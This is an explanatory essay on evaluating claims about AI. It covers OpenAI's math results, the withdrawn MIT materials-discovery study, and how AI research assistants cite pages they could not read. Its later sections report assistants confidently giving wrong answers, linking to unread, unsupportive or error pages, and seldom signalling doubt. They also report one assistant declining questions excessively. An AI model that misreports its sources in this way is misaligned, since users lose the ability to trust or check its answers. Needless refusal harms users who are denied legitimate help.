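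How much humans contributed is less certain. A prompt that suggests the right method leaves the model less to do, and outsiders can inspect only ten prompts. For the August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's system generated the arguments and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Publishing every prompt would answer most of the remaining questions.

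### 372 out of 4,000

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, which falls to 5.9% if we count only the problems that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved. Both rates are low, but these were problems that mathematicians had not solved.

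Publishing the number of attempts was an improvement on August, when Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that it had tried about 500 to get its ten results, a rate of 2%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model became almost five times better by October. The 2% is hearsay, and OpenAI may have chosen harder problems in August. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in another earlier announcement, which also shows how much the rate can vary with the problems. (That 45% has nothing to do with the share of papers with Lean code.)

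The 9.3% also doesn't reflect the time spent on failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If failed attempts took as long, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem on which OpenAI published a result.

The success rate also doesn't show what fraction of the model's claimed proofs are correct. Suppose the model produced claimed proofs for 600 problems and OpenAI rejected 228 of them before publication. The success rate would still be 9.3%, but only 62% of the claimed proofs would have survived. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month reading one needs to know that second percentage, which can't be calculated from OpenAI's count of attempts.

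Reliability also depends on how the model does when it retries a problem. It might solve the same 9.3% of problems every time and never the others. Or it might have a 9.3% chance on each problem at every attempt, in which case ten independent attempts would solve about 62% of them (1 − 0.907¹⁰). One attempt per problem produces the same rate in both cases. In October OpenAI was working to release the model. A release would let outsiders run it several times on a fixed list of open problems and publish every failure as well as every proof.

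## A withdrawn MIT study whose data no outsider had seen

Outsiders can run a released model and compare results, but they can't repeat an experiment inside a firm whose name they don't know. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about such an experiment on arXiv, a public repository for research that has not yet passed peer review. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, he wrote that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large US firm discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in his data.

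### The claimed experiment

According to the paper, 1,018 scientists at the firm worked on new materials. They told the tool which properties a material should have, and it generated recipes for them to choose from. The firm supposedly gave the tool to randomly chosen teams in stages. This is a strong design because the teams still waiting show what would have happened without the tool. If teams with the tool went from 10 discoveries a year to 15 while the waiting teams went from 10 to 11, researchers would attribute four extra discoveries to the tool instead of five.

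The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study* gives the other main results as 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. The top tenth of scientists gained most, with an 81% increase, yet the scientists in the study were broadly dissatisfied with the tool.

The Wall Street Journal article *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* (Lahart, 2024) quoted two leading MIT economists. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, said "It's fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored". Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* reports that Nature and The Atlantic also covered the paper. A witness had already cited it in testimony to Congress in November.

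### What the economists could vouch for

Economists often analyse confidential company records under data-use agreements, promising not to publish the records or, in many cases, the firm's name. Toner-Rodgers said a former classmate at the firm had told him about the experiment. Readers could neither ask the firm whether it had taken place nor rerun his analysis.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025), a later Wall Street Journal article, mentions nobody else who had examined the original records. It reports that MIT's economists have since discussed scrutinising the raw data behind students' papers, which suggests they did not routinely do so before. Toner-Rodgers thanked 21 people on the first page of his paper, but someone can comment on a draft without seeing the data.

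Acemoglu and Autor could judge whether the design was sound and whether the results would matter if the data were real. Their praise was much weaker evidence that the data were real, because a well-written paper with made-up data can impress an economist as much as a genuine study. Suppose leading economists would praise 60 of 100 such papers with real data and 50 of 100 with made-up data. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so their praise would raise a reader's confidence that the data were real only from 90% to just under 92%.

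Lahart noted that the results challenged both Acemoglu's pessimism about AI and Autor's optimism. Their praise therefore looked disinterested, and probably was, but even an unbiased expert needs access to the records. Hardwig required that a chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. Newspaper readers relied on the professors, who relied on the word of one student, Toner-Rodgers.

### The doubts and MIT's notice

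Around the end of 2024 the paper reached Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Dugan and Lahart report that he thought the technology sounded too good for the time when it was supposedly used. He knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate and took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February.

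Corning had meanwhile complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won control of the address. Its holder could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning, though Dugan and Lahart do not report that anyone did.

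On 16 May 2025, MIT wrote in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It cited student privacy laws and its own policy as reasons for not disclosing the review's outcome. The notice refers to "the effects of misconduct" without describing the misconduct. It does not name Toner-Rodgers, but says the author is no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussions.

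Others went further than MIT. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, called the work "entirely fraudulent". Dugan and Lahart wrote that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the whole study. He told fellow students that the data were real but that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M told the Wall Street Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor given him data, though this does not rule out another company. But MIT's verdict covers the data as well as the paperwork, so his explanation would not make the results credible.

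MIT understood that arXiv accepted withdrawal requests only from a paper's authors. It had told Toner-Rodgers to submit one, but he had not, so MIT itself asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. A commenter on the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* (2025) objected to the word "retracted" in its title, saying that MIT had only withdrawn its support and that arXiv had apparently not acted yet.

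MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. According to The BS Detector, he said on his website that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it, an encouraging response that does not commit a journal to publishing. No refereed journal had published the paper before MIT's notice, so there was no journal article to retract.

### Signs in the paper and signs that came later

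Anyone with a calculator could have found mistakes in the appendix. Toner-Rodgers marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 1.86, but significance at that level requires a ratio of 2.58. In another table he made the opposite mistake, leaving the 1% mark off estimates more than ten standard errors from zero. Honest papers also contain mistakes like these, but these would have justified asking for the calculations.

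The setting was also odd. In the forum post, a physicist who works on computational materials science asks why a company would run a large experiment from 2020 onwards and then give the data to a student who had not yet begun his PhD when the experiment started. A personal contact can explain such access, so this was suspicious but not conclusive.

Few of the paper's readers knew enough to spot other signs. The physicist doubted that anyone would use one tool to design ceramics, glasses and polymers, because these materials differ so widely and glasses are especially hard to model. The BS Detector points out that Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the atomic structures of new and old materials, which is hard even for specialists, but gave almost no details. His graph of the results also closely resembled one in a paper on drug development that he cited. When the paper first came out,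 the materials scientist Robert Palgrave publicly raised doubts about measuring the "novelty" of materials.

The results were also remarkably clean, with a significant gain on nearly every measure of success. If outcomes were independent, a real study with an 80% chance of detecting each of ten effects would detect all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The actual chance would be higher because outcomes for the same scientists tend to be correlated. One commenter on the forum post found it strange that the best scientists gained most, because AI usually helps weaker workers more. Another thought the overall gain plausible, since companies that sell machine learning for materials research had long reported needing 50% to 70% fewer experiments.

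Some of the strongest evidence became public only later. In December 2024, ordinary readers could not have known about the faked agreement, and Corning had not yet complained about the web address. Readers also didn't have the earlier drafts that Dugan and Lahart reviewed. In the April 2024 draft, the scientists worked in 421 teams, and by September the number was 221. If both drafts covered 1,018 scientists, the average team grew from 2.4 people to 4.6. The share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Changes that large need an explanation, even though researchers do correct their data between drafts, and anyone with both versions could have asked for one.

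The companies' denials fall somewhere in between, because a journalist could have contacted the companies before publishing. The BS Detector used details in the paper to narrow the possible firms to 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning. Calling all four might not have settled the matter, since a company can decline to comment, but four denials would have been a serious warning.

It would be unfair to expect every reader to have recognised the problem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 papers of this kind rests on invented data, and the signs visible in December were 20 times as common in invented studies as in real ones. These signs would raise the chance that the data were invented to only about 2%. That is far too low to accuse anyone, but it justifies asking the firm to confirm that the data exist.

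It is hard to estimate how often economists invent data. Ansell's *Performing the Social Sciences* (2026) cites The Economist's count of only four retractions ever in the five leading economics journals, and discusses a new one at the *American Economic Review*. So few retractions could mean that economists seldom invent data, or that few people check.

### Citations before and after the notice

Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official documents that cite the paper, a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March 2025 and a European Central Bank publication of 1 April. Both appeared after MIT had begun its confidential review but more than six weeks before its notice, so outsiders who looked for a withdrawal would have found none. Toner-Rodgers was still promoting the work, and had presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March. For 131 days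 after Elkan's email, Acemoglu and Autor knew of serious doubts about the paper that had not been made public.

The order of events matters here, and secondary sources can get it wrong. Stanford's list dates a TechCrunch article about MIT's disavowal to 7 May, nine days before the disavowal. The correct date is probably 17 May.

The physicist wrote that academic papers had already cited the study dozens of times by May. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, had also cited it in arguing that AI might match human abilities by 2030. Such documents stay online after a withdrawal, and readers can keep getting the 44% figure from them unless someone adds a warning. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who had described the study on his blog in February, later put a notice about the paper above his original text. The Decoder, which had also covered the study, published a new article about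 MIT's statement. News readers will see a new article, but a notice on the old page also reaches people who find that page through a search years later.

Indirect citations are harder to catch. If someone takes the 44% from the central bank's document and cites only the bank, a program that checks the bibliography for retracted papers will find nothing wrong.

A reader who learns of the withdrawal should return to the belief they held before the paper. Suppose someone thought there was a 40% chance that AI tools greatly speed up materials research, and gave the study a likelihood ratio of 5. They would have moved to 77%, and should now go back to 40%. They should not go lower, because unreliable data in favour of a claim are not evidence against it. They should also drop any extra confidence they took from the official documents that cited the study.

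### An author with no product to sell

Researchers can have a stake in their results because they have careers to advance. Current and former MIT students told Dugan and Lahart about pressure to do revelatory work, and one said that some professors expected bigger results earlier than ever. A reader who trusts disinterested sources more than companies would still have given Toner-Rodgers's paper extra credit, because he was not selling the AI tool.

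The paper was also much harder to check than most company claims. When OpenAI publishes a benchmark score, readers know whose model it is, and outsiders can often test the model after release. Anthropic redacted its evidence on research speed, but METR had seen that evidence and could describe its limits. Nobody could review the materials study's evidence in this way without knowing which firm it came from.

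Confidential data can still be checked. An editor or supervisor can sign the same confidentiality agreement as the researcher, then ask the firm to confirm that the experiment took place and provide the records directly. They should use the contact details on the firm's official website, because an address supplied by the author could lead back to the author. The editor can then publish a statement that an unnamed firm confirmed the data.

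Requiring researchers to publish their data would help, since invented records are likely to contain inconsistencies that outsiders can find. But someone would still have to confirm where the data came from, because public data can also have an unknown origin. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes an open-access dataset that entered the medical literature although nobody had validated it.

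### How to check whether a paper has been withdrawn

A check takes a few minutes:

1. Search for the paper's exact title together with "withdrawn", "retracted" or "no confidence". MIT's notice gives the title but not the author's name, so a search for the name alone could miss it.
2. Open the paper's current page on arXiv or the journal's website and look for a notice. A saved PDF will not show anything that happened after the download.
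3. Search the Retraction Watch Database. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), it lists more than 59,000 retractions and is now part of Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for research papers. Finding nothing there is less reassuring for a preprint, because a university can disown one without any journal issuing a retraction.
4. Look for statements from the author's institution and from the experts whose praise made the paper well known.
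5. If the figure comes from a report or news article, trace it to the original paper and check that paper's status.
6. Record the date of the check and repeat it just before publication.

Anyone who still needs to mention the result should put its status in the same sentence as the number, as in "Toner-Rodgers reported a 44% increase in materials discovered, but MIT disowned the data in May 2025."

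## AI research assistants and the pages they cannot open

Many people now trace a figure to its original paper by asking an AI research assistant, a language model that searches the web and writes an answer with links. Someone who does the tracing by hand notices when a page fails to open, but a link in the assistant's answer looks the same whether the assistant read the whole page, two lines of it or none.

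### From a question to a cited answer

Asked what GPT-6 Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3, a typical assistant goes through four steps:

1. The model writes one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns titles, addresses and a short excerpt from each page. In *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of how web agents cope with closed pages, the search tool returns the first five results.
3. The model picks some of these results, and a program fetches the pages. A simple program takes whatever the server sends first. A slower one opens the page in a browser and waits for its scripts to run.
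4. The model writes the answer from the excerpts, the fetched text and what it learned in training, and attaches links.

Larger systems divide this work among several copies of a model. In the system examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), "researcher" models each write a one-page note, and a writer model produces the report from those notes and a numbered list of addresses. The writer can therefore cite a page it has never seen. If a researcher's note gives a score but leaves out the harness used to produce it, the writer cannot add that detail back.

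The fetched copy may also be old. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that assistants reuse pages they fetched for other people, so a publisher's edit takes between 30 minutes and a day or more to appear in answers. Assistants don't tell users how old the copy is, and users cannot ask for a fresh one. OpenAI changed several scores in its Astra launch post within hours of publishing it, so an assistant answering that evening could have cited the post for a score it no longer contained. The study also found that OpenAI's system fetches pages in certain formats, including CSV, and then discards them without telling the user. Many testers publish benchmark data in CSV.

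### Where a claim loses its source

A server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Many programs treat any page with that code as read. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested this assumption on 7,293 pages in October 2026. A simple program received a 200 for 60.2% of them, but 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. They contained a bot check, an error notice, or an empty frame that a script was supposed to fill. The language model that classified the responses was somewhat too strict, and a closer review of one part of the data lowered the estimate for that part from 25.5% to 20.0%.

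The results were worse for 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in an earlier dataset. Only 52.1% returned a 200 status code, and 23.2% of those had no usable content, so the program could read about 40% of the cited pages. Zhang used a single location and a deliberately polite program, and a commercial assistant may be able to read more. Opening every page in a browser helps, but it increased the typical time per page from 1.6 seconds to 19.7. A faster method is to flag any page that has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the site's home page, or resembles what the site returns for a nonsense address. This caught 79% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

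An accurate search excerpt can still leave out a condition needed to interpret a number. OpenAI's table listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and explained part of the difference in a footnote. A search excerpt of that row would omit the footnote.

When an assistant cannot open the original, it often finds a copy. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that in February 2025 ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. A faithful repost does the reader little harm, but it may lack later corrections. Copies can also crowd out better evidence. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites work on the DeepHalluBench benchmark, which found that research agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. An agent would therefore tend to favour a press release it found reposted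 on ten sites.

If no page supplies an answer, the model can fall back on its training, which ended months or years earlier. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes several likely cases. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information, so a missing page was probably not the cause. Capability claims are especially vulnerable to this problem. A model trained in 2024 on reports that AI systems did badly on FrontierMath might repeat this in 2026, long after it had stopped being true.

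### Which sites turn AI programs away

A site's owners can list unwanted programs in a file called robots.txt, but programs can ignore it. The owners can also set the server to refuse those programs' requests. In Zhang's data, servers refused 21.5% of all requests and 25.7% of those for cited sources. Some sites instead sent a block page or a bot check with status code 200, which normally indicates success. Among the cited sources, 67% of these disguised refusals came from four hosts: the document-sharing site Scribd and the academic publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. An assistant can therefore be blocked from a research paper but still have access to a news story about it.

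Counts of sites that "block AI" need to define the phrase, because AI companies use separate programs to gather training data and to search. A newspaper that blocks only training programs is still open to an assistant's search program. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of start-up companies' sites, distinguishes the two kinds and counts a program as blocked if a site's robots.txt bars it from any of six test addresses.

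It is also unclear how well robots.txt restricts AI assistants. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never request the file. OpenAI told Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that publishers could use robots.txt to manage its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Both can be true if the crawler that builds the search index obeys the file and the program that opens a page for a user does not. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that its crawler was not supposed to read. It may have identified some of them from copies or quotations elsewhere.

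Blocking gives some companies an advantage that has nothing to do with their models. None of the 20 publishers in the February 2025 test blocked Microsoft's Copilot, probably because it shares a crawler with Bing and blocking it would remove them from Bing's search results. Google lets publishers block Gemini without leaving its search results, and only 10 of the 20 permitted Gemini's crawler. Access did not guarantee good answers, since Copilot declined more questions than any other tool even though it could in theory read everything.

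There is weaker evidence that legal disputes steer assistants towards Wikipedia. Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of Canada's public broadcaster CBC, found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests this may be because CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne also complained that assistants relied on Wikipedia too often, so the lawsuit may have little to do with it.

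Blocked pages can also distort comparisons between assistants. In Zhang's data, about 46% of the claims that AI systems had sourced through Google still had a readable page, compared with 33% of those sourced from a fixed collection of web text. If a tester counted every unreadable source as a bad citation, the assistants' scores would partly depend on whether the websites' pages were readable.

### Tests of citations in 2025 and 2026

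The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the February 2025 test. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave a passage from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They picked passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

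Few people use an assistant to identify a pasted passage, and the researchers ran each query only once. But the answers were easy to check and older tools could do the task easily, so the results were a reason to be wary of the products available that month. The tools also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

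In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, significant problems with sources in 31%, and significant problems with accuracy in 20%.

The 31% is an average across products that differed widely. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each, so the average without Gemini is 18%. The questions may have made Gemini look worse, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how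 AI companies use their work. Still, they published many of the faulty answers with explanations, and most of the errors are obvious.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested whether cited pages supported the sentences that cited them. They had 14 models write research reports and used a program to pair each sentence with its link. Another program fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

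Unreadable pages can explain only a little of this. A page with nothing but a bot check would also fail the relevance test, and only 6.3% of GPT-5.4's citations failed that test, while 52.3% failed the support test. The method may still have been too harsh in other ways. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without one, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. The judge was also given only 5,000 characters of each page when judging relevance. If it received no more when judging the facts, it would have missed any support further down the page.

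The paper gives a total of 130 research questions, but every model's success rate matches a whole number of successes out of 30. Claude Haiku 4.5's 83.3%, for example, is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 rounds to that percentage. Each model therefore probably answered 30 questions, or a multiple of 30.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools:

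| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, which the paper attributes to information overload. The 78.6% in the first row may rest on very few citations, since 11 supported claims out of 14 would give that figure. More searching also tends to produce longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Even so, a long list of sources is not evidence that an assistant has used them correctly.

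A citation can pass all of these tests and still mislead. If an assistant had repeated the comparison in The Next Web's launch report on Astra, the link would have worked and the page would have been relevant and fully supported the claim, but the comparison itself was mismatched. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

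### How long such findings last

These results come from products that their makers have since replaced. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of answers. In its own part of this study the following summer, the share fell to 37%. The improvement is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first test and free versions in the second.

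In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on 2 November 2026, Queen and Zou measured how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They repeated tests of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, fitted a trend to each finding, and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the original. They counted a finding as "expired" if no more than a fifth of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

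One of the expired findings concerns invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. This is a stronger result than the label "expired" requires, since the label allows a rate of up to about 11%, a fifth of the original. Turner (2026), writing on the blog Paired Ends the day after the study came out, reads its chart as showing that the best models' rate of invented references is at or near zero.

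Invented references still appear in the literature, however. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025. This is compatible with the finding about the newest models, because the estimate is for papers published a year earlier. Their writers may have used older or cheaper models, and even one bad reference per thousand would produce a very large total.

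Published research on AI often describes models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 published comparisons of language models and finds that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison was published. This is easy to miss when a writer generalises. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns one model's past result into a statement about all present ones. It recommends naming the system and dating the claim. An AI research assistant should do the same, for example by writing that eight search tools answered over 60% of the Tow Center's queries wrongly in February 2025, not that AI search is wrong 60% of the time.

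Some of these problems will remain as models improve. A better model can recognise a bot check or notice that an article is a repost, but it cannot read a page that the server blocks.

### What an assistant should cite

Under Wikipedia's citation guideline, editors should say where they read something. An editor who found a result in a newspaper's account of a paper should cite the newspaper, or cite the paper "as reported in" the newspaper, unless they have read the paper too. By the same rule, an assistant that could not open OpenAI's post can honestly write "Astra scored 99.9%, according to The Next Web", but adding a link to OpenAI's post would be dishonest unless the assistant marks the post as unread.

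Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors also should not reject a reliable source just because it is difficult or costly to access. A paywalled article or a book held by only a few libraries is still a valid source because somebody can check it. According to the EBU study, a paywalled article may likewise be the best source, but many users cannot verify it. In one of the study's examples, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that relied on a paywalled Le Monde article, and the evaluators could not trace the claim any further.

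The rule protects sources that somebody has read, so it doesn't allow an assistant to cite the body of an article after seeing only the headline and first paragraph. It also doesn't allow an assistant to get around access restrictions. The access policy in *AgentHeal* forbids agents from bypassing paywalls, disguising themselves or using somebody else's login, and directs them to official data services or other authoritative sources.

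The assistant also has to distinguish a claim it could not check from one that is false. Perplexity failed to do this when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one.

Zhang's study shows how often a careless checker would make this kind of mistake. Zhang took claims that their cited pages had supported in 2023 and tested whether the live pages still did. When every response with HTTP status 200 counted as the page, 21.9% of the citations seemed to have lost their support. After Zhang removed the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%. Of the 274 apparent failures, 217 were pages the program had not read.

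An assistant can avoid the confusion by matching its wording to what happened:

| What happened | What the assistant can write |
|---|---|
| The page opened and gives another figure | "OpenAI's post gives 4.2%, not 2%." |
| The whole page opened and has no figure | "OpenAI's post does not give a rate." |
| Only a search excerpt was available | "A search excerpt from OpenAI's post gives 4.2%. The full post did not open." |
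| The page did not open | "OpenAI's post did not open, so the 2% comes from a news report." |
| The search found no page | "A search on 5 September found no published rate." |

The fetching program has to pass the model a description of what it received. Zhang recommends labelling every page, for example as "content", "block" or "error page", so that the model doesn't have to infer this from the text. The assistant should also check for a retraction notice before relying on a paper, and save a copy of any page that might change.

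### A closed launch post and two news reports

Suppose a user asks an assistant on 5 September 2026 for Astra's hallucination rate. OpenAI's launch post first gave the rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2%, then changed it back. One news site copied the figure at 3 p.m. on 3 September, and another copied it at 6 p.m., when it was 2%. The assistant cannot open the post because OpenAI's server refuses its request.

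The assistant should first look for another route to the original, such as an archived copy or OpenAI's technical report. It cannot turn to an outside tester, because the hallucination test is OpenAI's own. If no route works, a good answer would be:

> OpenAI has reported a hallucination rate of either 4.2% or 2% for GPT-6 Astra, on its own test. A news report from 3 p.m. on 3 September gives 4.2%, and another from 6 p.m. gives 2%. Both cite OpenAI's launch post, which did not open today. OpenAI may have changed the figure, or one of the reports may be wrong. Sources: the two reports (read); OpenAI's launch post (not read).

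Several shortcuts would have given a worse answer. Using the later report would have given 2%, which OpenAI had already abandoned, and averaging the two would have given 3.1%, which nobody had measured. Counting reports would not have helped either, because five more sites could have copied the post at 6 p.m. An assistant that answered "2%" and linked to the launch post would have sent the user to a page that contradicted the answer.

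Two conflicting reports can both be right. For example, one might give Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 and the other its 62.7% score. The assistant should therefore check whether the test conditions differed before suggesting that either report is mistaken.

### Whether the caveats make answers unusable

The sample answer takes about 70 words to give a number that the user hoped to get in one word. If servers refused a quarter of a report's sources, as in Zhang's data, a report with 60 citations would need 15 explanations of this length, and most readers would soon skip them. An assistant can also be too cautious, as Copilot was in the Tow Center's test, where it declined more questions than it answered.

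A warning is useful only if the claims that carry it are wrong more often than the rest, so it also loses its value if an assistant attaches it to everything. In the same test, ChatGPT gave too few warnings to be much help. Even if all 15 had been on wrong answers, 119 of the other 185 answers (64%) would still have been wrong and carried no warning.

Part of the problem is how developers score their models. The EBU study quotes OpenAI researchers who argued in 2025 that training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is −0.6 at 20% and positive only above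 50%. The penalty has to be moderate, because a very large one would teach the model to decline almost every question.

Most caveats can be much shorter than the one in the sample answer. "According to Fortune" is enough to show where the number came from. A report can list its unread sources once at the end and reserve a full explanation for cases where the missing page could change the conclusion. For a hospital choosing a model, the difference between 2% and 4.2% may matter, because staff would have about twice as many false statements to catch at the higher rate. For someone who only wants a rough idea, one line that both reports support is enough: "OpenAI put Astra's hallucination rate at 2% to 4%, according to news reports."
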